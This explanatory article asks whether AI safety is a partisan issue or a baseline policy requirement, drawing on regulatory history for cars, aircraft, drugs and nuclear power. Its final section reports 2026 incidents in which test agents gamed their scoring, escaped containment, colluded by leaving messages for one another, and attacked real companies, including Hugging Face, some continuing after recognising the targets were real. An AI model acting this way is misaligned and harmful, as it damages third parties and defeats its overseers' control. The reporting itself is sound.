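# AI safety as a political dispute or a baseline requirement of technology policy

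## What "baseline" and "contested" mean in this debate

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop. It began as a technical field but is now also a subject of legislation, lobbying and election spending, above all in the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. One side holds that safe development should be a baseline requirement, a minimum condition that every covered developer must meet whichever party governs, with only the details left to politics. The model is airworthiness, since parties do not contest elections over whether aircraft should be fit to fly. Opponents answer that the proposed safety rules are a political choice like any other, and that they slow innovation, burden people who share their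 models openly and favour large companies.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a hoax.

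### Three questions under one word

Hardly anyone argues for unsafe AI. Disputes about "safety" are usually about something more specific, and it helps to separate three questions: whether AI should be safe (the goal), whether the law should require it (the legal duty), and what the rules should be and who should be in charge of them (the design).

The two party leaders in the House of Representatives agree that AI should be safe but disagree about whether to make safety a legal duty. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reported that in September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said AI must be "done safely" and then asked the companies to regulate themselves. He ruled out a moratorium because he feared losing ground to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act at once. People who already accept that government should do something still disagree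 about what form the policy should take. Nicole Alvarez, an analyst at the Center for American Progress, told the same reporters that almost everyone in Washington wants some policy response and that the real fight is over "what governance looks like".

Agreement that AI should be safe means little by itself, because it can hide a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is small can endorse safety without giving anything up. Trump's "hoax" remark expressed a disagreement about the facts, since denying the danger doesn't mean wanting AI to be dangerous.

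Political scientists distinguish between valence issues and position issues, and the distinction fits this debate. On a valence issue, nearly everyone wants the same outcome and parties compete over who delivers it. On a position issue, parties or voters want different outcomes. Donald Stokes drew this distinction in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), which criticised the economist Anthony Downs's theory that parties take positions on a line from left to right and each voter picks the nearest. Stokes objected that many issues can't be placed on such a line. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, illustrate both terms with the economy. All voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue. Whether to pursue a strong economy by raising taxes and social benefits or by cutting them is a position issue.

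AI safety may divide in the same way. The goal looks like a valence issue, while the design, like the details of most laws, looks like a position issue. The legal duty is harder to classify. People who call safety a baseline treat the duty as part of the goal, something any sensible government would impose, while people who call safety political treat it as part of the design. Parties can still fight over a valence issue, as they do over who can be trusted with the economy, and they could fight just as hard over who can be trusted with AI.

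For AI safety to count as a baseline in practice, three things would have to be true:

- Voters and politicians in both main parties want the goal.
- They also accept a legal duty that binds developers.
- The duty survives a change of government.

Agreement that AI should be safe is, by itself, weak evidence that safety is a baseline requirement. Everyone wants a strong economy too, but no law requires anyone to produce one. Votes for binding rules are the best evidence that politicians accept a duty. Whether a rule will last takes longest to establish, because it is tested only when a party that did not write the rule takes power and leaves the rule in place. Legal form also matters, because a president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas a statute stands until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

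All of this concerns how politics treats safety, not whether safety *ought* to be a baseline. A rule can deserve to be a minimum standard even if one party opposes it, and two parties can agree on a bad rule.

### Narrow and wide senses of safety

In the narrow sense, AI safety is about preventing catastrophe. The two main worries are misuse, such as using a model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and loss of control, where operators cannot stop a system from pursuing aims they did not choose. In the wide sense, the term also includes everyday harms such as fraud, lost jobs, biased hiring software, and chatbots that endanger children.

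The meaning of "AI safety" has changed over time and still depends on the speaker. Before the current debate, the term referred to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* recalled in 2023. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, Higher Ground Institute director Kate Gage lists four current uses. She finds that safety researchers mean the risk of extinction, ethics researchers mean bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters mean the protection of children, while technology investors and executives on the right see the word as a disguise for regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

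The tension between the two senses became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training their most advanced models for at least six months. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, researchers who already worked on the social harms of AI complained that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and overlooked damage the industry was already doing.

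Legislators often include both senses in one document. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* summarises a framework that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released in October 2026. The framework combines federal standards against cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats and loss of human control with protections for children and workers, and human oversight of decisions about jobs, health care and credit. Other bills address only the wide sense. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, written by a critic of such laws, describes bipartisan proposals to keep AI companions away from minors, restrict digital replicas of people's voices and faces, and make public companies report the jobs they replace with AI.

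Agreement on AI safety in the wide sense does not show that there is agreement in the narrow sense. For example, a senator who votes to protect children from chatbots has not taken a position on whether developers should test if their models could help someone make bioweapons.

### From promises to bans

"Regulation" can mean anything from a public announcement to a ban. The measures under discussion can be roughly ranked by how much of the decision they take away from the developer.

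| Measure | What the developer has to do | Who judges the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary promises | Nothing by law; the company may keep, change or drop its commitments | The company |
| Published safety plans | Write down how it will assess and limit severe risks, publish the plan and follow it | The company, in public view |
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong | The company first, then officials |
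| Independent audits | Open its models and records to outside examiners | An auditor |
| Licensing | Get permission before it trains or releases a model | A regulator |
| Bans and pauses | Stop a class of work, for a time or for good | The legislature |

Johnson's appeal to the companies to regulate themselves is the lowest step. It cannot be a baseline, because it does not bind a company that makes no promises. Moderate bills usually provide for published plans, incident reports and audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes one such bill, the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties in the House. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already have support from the large developers and the safety advocates.

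Under a licensing rule, a company needs official approval before it can release a model, whereas a reporting rule lets it release the model unless it has broken a specific requirement. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since Cantwell's auditors would have to verify a developer's safeguards before a release, which comes close to requiring permission. A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal goes further by requiring developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their most advanced models before deployment, and Reason treats the department's review as a condition of going to market. The standing objection to licences is that large firms will influence the agency that grants them. *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) reports that Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications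 Commission who favours some kind of AI regulator, raised this objection himself.

Prohibitions are at the top. According to WLRN, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban "superintelligence", which they defined in part as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance.

Any of the binding steps could be the baseline. Two people may both say that safety should be a minimum requirement when one means a published document and the other means a government licence. A critic of licensing may not object to incident reports.

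### Whom a rule covers, and which government makes it

Most proposals in the narrow sense apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and to the frontier developers that train them, but not to ordinary software. A common way to identify these models is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate the amount by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). By that estimate, a model with a trillion parameters crosses 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers can therefore work out before training whether a model will cross the threshold. But computation is only a rough measure of danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with less of it.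 Legislators can also base rules on the company instead. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (or "weights") anyone can download, run and modify, raise a separate difficulty. A developer runs a closed model on its own computers and can correct it or switch it off. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers to keep a way of shutting their systems down, which is hard to picture for a model that others have downloaded. Much of the argument about open weights concerns marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do without it.

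Another dispute is over whether Washington or the states should set the rules. Preemption means that a federal law or action displaces state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Saxena reports, a House Republican and a House Democrat released draft legislation that would have displaced state laws on how developers build AI models, but not state rules on how people use AI. The preemption would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. A milder form, floor preemption, displaces only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so states may still demand more.

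Preemption makes votes hard to interpret. A supporter of strict rules may oppose a federal safety bill because it would erase a stricter state law, and a sceptic may back the bill for the same reason. The sides also don't match party stereotypes. In WYSO's report, the head of a centre-left industry group prefers mainly federal rules, while a fellow at a conservative family-policy institute defends the states and praises Texas, Florida and Utah for holding technology companies to account.

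### The camps

Journalists and organisers have drawn several maps of the people involved. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) and the November 2026 edition of the guide by Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, largely overlap, and between them they give these camps:

- Accelerationists and the "tech right" want AI built faster and with few rules, and many of them warn that regulation would let China overtake the United States.
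- The AI safety camp believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for frontier developers; it overlaps with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds safety research.
- AI ethics researchers put existing harms first, such as biased software and mass surveillance, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.
- Those who see AI as a "normal technology" follow Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare it to electricity and reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts, in the summary of the Berkman Klein Center (2025).
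- Populists on the left object less to the technology than to the companies and wealthy individuals who control it.
- Populists on the right fear for jobs, children and traditional values, and distrust the large technology firms.
- Pragmatists, a label of Gage's, work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

The boundaries between these camps are not sharp. Texas Public Radio counts effective altruists as a separate camp, but Gage does not, and many people would fit into two or three camps.

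These camps cross party lines. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* places Hawley among conservatives who see more danger than opportunity in rapid development, which sets him against the accelerationists around a president of his own party. Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, both called for restrictions at the same Washington conference in September 2026. Two years earlier, Mehlman and Perault had argued that the new dividing line ran between optimists about regulation, who trust government to contain the risks, and sceptics, who expect rules to protect established companies from competition. The sceptics included Andreessen Horowitz, a libertarian-minded venture capital firm, and the Open Markets Institute, a left-leaning anti-monopoly group that had given a committee of the British Parliament much the same warning.

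Some of the camps now spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, finance the Leading the Future network, which wants one federal law in place of state rules. Anthropic finances much of the rival Public First network, which wants binding rules for frontier developers. Gage notes that each network runs one arm for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans.

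## The case for a minimum standard, drawn from other hazardous technologies

The argument for making safety a legal minimum is older than AI. Reformers made versions of it about steamboat boilers, meat and mines. It depends on claims about how companies behave when their products can badly hurt people who never bought them, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that machines will take over.

### Why a market may supply too little safety

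Suppose a criminal uses a company's model to shut down a power grid. The company would lose customers and some of its reputation, but hospitals and households would suffer most of the damage. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. A company that counts only its own losses will spend less on prevention than if it had to count everyone's.

Customers can't easily correct this by choosing the safer product, because they can't tell which one it is. "The Market for 'Lemons'" (Akerlof 1970) explains how, when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer a price that suits an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality falls. A business that tries an AI model for a week will learn whether it writes decent code, but not whether thieves could copy its weights or whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen. Bystanders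 have even less influence than customers because they aren't buying anything.

Competition adds to the problem if caution delays a launch. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and safety work costs each of them 10. If only one company skips the work, it launches sooner and takes 70. But every company that skips it also creates an expected loss of 10 for each company, because an accident at one would frighten the other's customers too. Their profits are then as follows.

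| | B spends on safety | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends on safety** | A 40, B 40 | A 10, B 60 |
| **A skips it** | A 60, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

Company A earns more by skipping safety work whatever B does. It earns 60 instead of 40 if B does the work, and 30 instead of 10 if B skips it. The same is true for B, so both skip it and earn 30, when both could have earned 40. Mutual promises don't help much, because each company still gains by breaking its own. A fine of more than 20 for skipping the work does help, because doing it then earns more in every case. Both companies then earn 40 instead of 30, which is one honest reason for a developer to ask for a law that binds it.

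The numbers are invented, and the result depends on assuming that caution loses customers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it always does, citing self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of four large companies, came to lead the field, while Cruise was about to close and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so some of the reward for caution came from regulators. They also agree that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and have ended once regulation made companies bear the consequences of their own carelessness.

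The threat of lawsuits may not be enough to replace a regulator. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that a court can't take more from a company than the company owns. Say a developer has $5 billion, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $20 million precaution would lower the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth buying because it prevents an expected $100 million of harm, but the developer won't buy it because it saves the developer only an expected $5 million. The Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 was close to this case. The Japanese government took control of the plant's owner the following year and by 2016 put the total cost at about 21.5 trillion yen, far more than the company could have paid.

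A common minimum standard deals with these problems together. It makes every covered company spend on prevention, whether or not it would bear the damage from an accident. Inspectors can examine what customers can't, and complying doesn't put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals must comply too. The company also spends the money before an accident, while it can still afford to. This doesn't prove that any particular rule is worth its cost, and the argument weakens if the law doesn't apply to important competitors or if officials can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

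### The car safety law of 1966

The US government regulated trains, ships and aircraft long before it regulated car design. It left car design to the states, more than half of which had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). About 49,000 people died on the roads in 1965. Car manufacturers blamed bad drivers and bad roads.

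The bill that President Lyndon Johnson's administration sent to Congress in March 1966 allowed the government to set vehicle safety standards but did not require it to. Abraham Ribicoff, a Democratic senator who had led a year of hearings on traffic deaths, wanted the bill to require them. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the Senate Commerce Committee adopted that change despite the industry's opposition. By then General Motors had badly hurt the industry's side by hiring detectives to follow Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The company's chief executive had to apologise to Ribicoff's subcommittee.

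The Senate passed the stronger bill by 76 to 0 in June, and the House passed its version by 371 to 0 in August. (The Levin Center gives the House vote as 365 to 0, which may be the later vote on the final text.) When Johnson signed the law, he called safety "a normal cost of doing business". He also said that the head of the new agency would work with manufacturers on "reasonable yet realistic safety standards", according to the LBJ Library's text of the speech (1966). When Congress voted, few people had yet had to agree on a specific standard.

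Disputes over car safety resumed as soon as there were federal standards. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, a collection of industry complaints compiled by advocates of regulation, includes Lee Iacocca's remark to President Nixon that shoulder harnesses and headrests were "complete wastes of money". General Motors wanted the government to drop its requirement for passive restraints, meaning airbags or belts that fasten themselves. The Reagan administration did so in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled two years later that officials had not justified the decision, and in 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags. Safety advocates also lost some disputes, as in 1974, when Congress banned the government from requiring a widely hated device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

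Congress has kept the basic legal duty on car safety through every change of party since 1966. The Trump administration now claims credit for the results, as in the U.S. Department of Transportation's April release, *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The goal of car safety has become a valence issue, one where almost everyone wants the same outcome, and the legal duty is settled, but the design of individual standards is as political as ever.

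The number of lives the law saved is harder to establish than either side of the AI debate tends to assume. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) gives deaths per 100 million miles driven.

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.08 |
| 1946 | 9.35 |
| 1961 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 5.50 |
| 1980 | 3.35 |
| 2024 | 1.19 |

The US traffic death rate per mile driven fell by about 3.2 per cent a year in the 45 years before the 1966 federal vehicle safety law and by about 2.6 per cent a year in the 58 years after it. A critic could fairly say that roads were already getting safer without federal standards. A supporter could answer that the rate rose between 1961 and 1966 and began falling again soon after the law passed. These figures can't show how much the law helped, because roads, medical care and drinking habits were changing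 too. The rate has kept falling, to an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

Studies of the equipment itself provide better evidence. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a report for the federal road safety agency, used measurements of how well each device works to estimate that the devices together saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This total overstates what the standards achieved by themselves, because it includes lives saved by devices that manufacturers fitted before a rule required them, or that no rule ever required, and because it depends heavily on people wearing seat belts.

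Advocates often cite a much larger figure. The Levin Center repeats a claim by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaigning group, that the legal changes saved more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. Assuming that the death rate would have stayed at its 1966 level for half a century gives almost exactly that number. That assumption is not believable given the trend over the previous 45 years, and it means crediting the law with every later improvement, whatever its cause.

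In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who felt better protected drove less carefully, and that this cancelled the benefit of safety regulation. Some drivers may well behave that way, but Kahane reports that the death rate per mile for people inside cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012. Even though other causes contributed, that fall is hard to reconcile with complete cancellation.

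### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear power

Aviation comes closest to having a minimum standard that began with broad agreement. In the early 1920s anyone could build an aeroplane and sell rides in it, and crashes were putting off passengers, investors and insurers, so much of the industry wanted federal rules. Congress failed for several years to agree on a bill, then passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which required licences for pilots and certificates of airworthiness for aircraft. Safety didn't improve at once, and by a widely repeated estimate US airlines still had about one fatal accident for every million miles flown in 1929.

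*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Jet engines, radar and the airlines' own sharing of safety data contributed to this improvement, along with regulation. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, are a warning about enforcement, because US regulators had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing.

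Medicines have no comparable death rate, so the evidence comes from particular disasters. In 1937, a liquid antibacterial drug made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. The manufacturer had not tested it for safety, and no law required it to. Congress made safety testing mandatory in 1938. Under that law, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), later refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, and the FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States.

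The thalidomide scandal changed the law again. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years attacking drug companies over their prices and claims, but the industry and its allies had weakened his bill by the time the story broke in July 1962. Within months the Senate passed a stronger bill by 78 to 0 and the House by 347 to 0. It required companies to prove that a drug worked. They already had to prove that it was safe, and that older rule had kept thalidomide off the American market.

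Nuclear power had a licensing rule before it had an industry, because the government had owned the technology since the war. When Congress opened it to private companies in 1954, senators fought bitterly over public and private ownership of electricity, but much less over whether reactors should need a licence. The industry has therefore never operated without licensing, so there is no earlier safety record to compare with its current one. Hannah Ritchie, in *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, estimates that nuclear power causes 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, against about 25 for coal. A 1957 law required reactor owners to carry insurance and capped what they would have to pay beyond it, which gave nuclear companies a subsidy alongside strict safety regulation.

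The unanimous votes of 1962 and 1966 are poor evidence that the public and industry had agreed all along, because in both cases companies resisted until a scandal made resistance too damaging. Supporters of AI rules can find this somewhat encouraging, since present opposition doesn't show that safety will always be contested. But legislators in those cases already knew that people had died and had a fairly clear idea of why. Supporters answer that waiting for the same proof is reckless if the first disaster could be very large. A commenter on the pro-technology newsletter Roots of Progress raised the opposite worry, that nobody can tell ahead of time what the actual risks are.

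### When a baseline costs too much

Before he studied car regulation, Peltzman had criticized drug regulation in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which compared the number of new medicines before and after the 1962 amendments. Companies introduced about 41 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he built a statistical model from the earlier years. It predicted that the number would have stayed near its old level, and he attributed the shortfall to the amendments. He judged that patients lost more from missing out on useful drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net effect like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

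This objection is serious because the victims of delay are hard to identify. A regulator who approves a dangerous drug will face a scandal, but one who delays a good drug will probably never meet the people it would have saved. An AI regulator would have the same incentives.

Later work supports part of Peltzman's case. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not adopt the same rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Something besides American law was therefore making new drugs harder to find, but the law probably made the fall considerably worse. Peltzman was less convincing on the law's benefits. He thought the market had already kept most useless drugs out, but expert panels and the FDA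 reviewed 3,443 products from before 1962 and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

His finding applies most directly to licensing and has little relevance to a duty to publish a safety plan or report accidents. Studies of privacy law and investment raise a related worry about the cost of rules for digital products.

People who fear that safety rules will kill a technology often cite nuclear power. US utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s, and coal plants supplied much of the electricity instead. If Ritchie's figures are roughly right, a rule that made reactors slightly safer but led utilities to burn more coal could have caused many deaths.

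Regulation's contribution to the collapse is disputed. Orders were already falling before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, as growth in electricity demand slowed and borrowing became expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) found that changing safety rules were one of several causes of rising costs, as was falling productivity on building sites. South Korea also licensed its reactors, but *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that its costs fell over time.

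Roots of Progress separates safety engineering from regulatory review, which comparisons with nuclear power usually conflate. In a reply to readers, it praised safety engineering such as containment buildings, and blamed the nuclear industry's decline on a review-and-approval system in which officials had no incentive to weigh costs against benefits. It favors effective safety engineering for AI without such an agency. This is a good argument about how to design a baseline, but it leaves open who would make a reluctant developer do the engineering.

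### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is more fundamental: they deny that an AI model is the right thing to regulate for safety. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose effects depend on how people use it and arrive over decades. Inspectors can check whether an aircraft does its one job safely, but a model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The harm comes from how an attacker combines harmless-looking steps, and the model may be given only one of them.

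They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI model. Email filters and secure browsers stop fraudulent messages whoever wrote them, and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials stop a would-be poisoner whether or not a chatbot helped. They call this approach resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. They call the alternative nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also think it would concentrate the market, so that one flaw in a popular model could expose everyone who relied on it.

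They also argue that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so estimates rest on personal judgement and differ enormously.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) accepted much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but not their view of the risks. He argued that AI is unusual because its developers don't know what abilities a new model will have, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that openly available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so restrictions gain little time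 unless governments keep tightening them. They also noted that US officials once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking.

In the 1966 debate, carmakers also said that safety depended on use, and they were partly right, since drivers cause most crashes. Congress regulated the car anyway because a safer car protects people from bad driving. The comparison fails if AI has no equivalent of the seat belt, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that training a model to refuse harmful requests is too easy to get around. But a developer can also protect its model's weights from theft, test the model before release and keep its experiments contained, none of which requires guessing a user's intentions.

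Containment matters because harm can occur before there are any users. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made this point in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test in July 2026. She argued that the episode exposed a large blind spot in AI policy. A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would have come too late, and better email filters would not have helped much either.

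Resilience also has an externality problem, because hospitals, schools and small utilities would have to pay for defences against dangers that AI companies helped to create. Many of them have neither the money nor the staff. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that resilience needs public investment and that the US government's record on it has been poor. They suspect that restrictions on companies attract politicians partly because a president can impose them alone, while resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies.

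They disagree less with supporters of a moderate baseline than the argument over licences suggests. In their first essay, they endorse transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful events and protection for whistleblowers, arguing that these would help whichever view of AI turns out to be right. In their second, they list transparency and auditing among the points on which both camps agree, and note that the federal government had still taken no concrete action on them.

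## What AI incidents and tests show about the danger

The break-in at Hugging Face that Toner wrote about was the most serious of several incidents that became public in the summer of 2026. In each, AI agents under test acted against real companies or people that the testers had not meant to involve. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools and writing out its reasoning as it goes. Supporters of binding rules say the incidents prove that developers can't contain their own models. Sceptics answer that nobody was physically hurt and that the companies fixed the problems themselves.

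### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers and relied on sealed-off virtual machines to contain them.

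Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck on these tasks kept looking for other ways to get a passing mark. They found unknown flaws in a shared internal service and used it to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

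OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from the non-profit groups METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. The investigation counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers within hours of finding one another, but their reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

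Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. A second stopped for the same reason, then resumed when another agent posted a message giving it permission. A few refused to take part.

Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with public models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of another firm, Modal, and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

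Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, told the police and went public on 16 July. Neither it nor OpenAI knew then who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an internal alarm led OpenAI's staff to their own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff learned of the connection when they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that it already had.

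OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity disabled the shared service, which OpenAI rebuilt before resuming testing. The company had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

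After the attack, OpenAI restricted access to the research model that had led it, paused some training, and made that monitoring mandatory for tests of its stronger models. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and California's opened an investigation.

The METR and Redwood findings are the best outside evidence about the attack, but they have limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed not to examine how the company had investigated the incident or planned to fix the problem, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledged that, while editing the report, they had in mind the risk that companies would stop inviting outside investigators. They say they still stand by their conclusions.

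### Break-ins during Anthropic's and the British government's tests

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Six of the 141,006 test runs had involved break-ins affecting three real organisations, the earliest in April. A contractor, Irregular, supplied the test environment, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about its internet connection. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did.

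The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One of them belonged to a security firm, whose credentials the model then used to get further into the firm's network. The model had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.
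- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. It had stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs and told the victims four days later. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, also records a temporary halt in training.

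Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its makers intend. That is a fair description of the internet connection, which the models could use without breaking through any barrier. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking a system after recognising that it was real, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

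In the same month, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release, had incidents during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in about one in five of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

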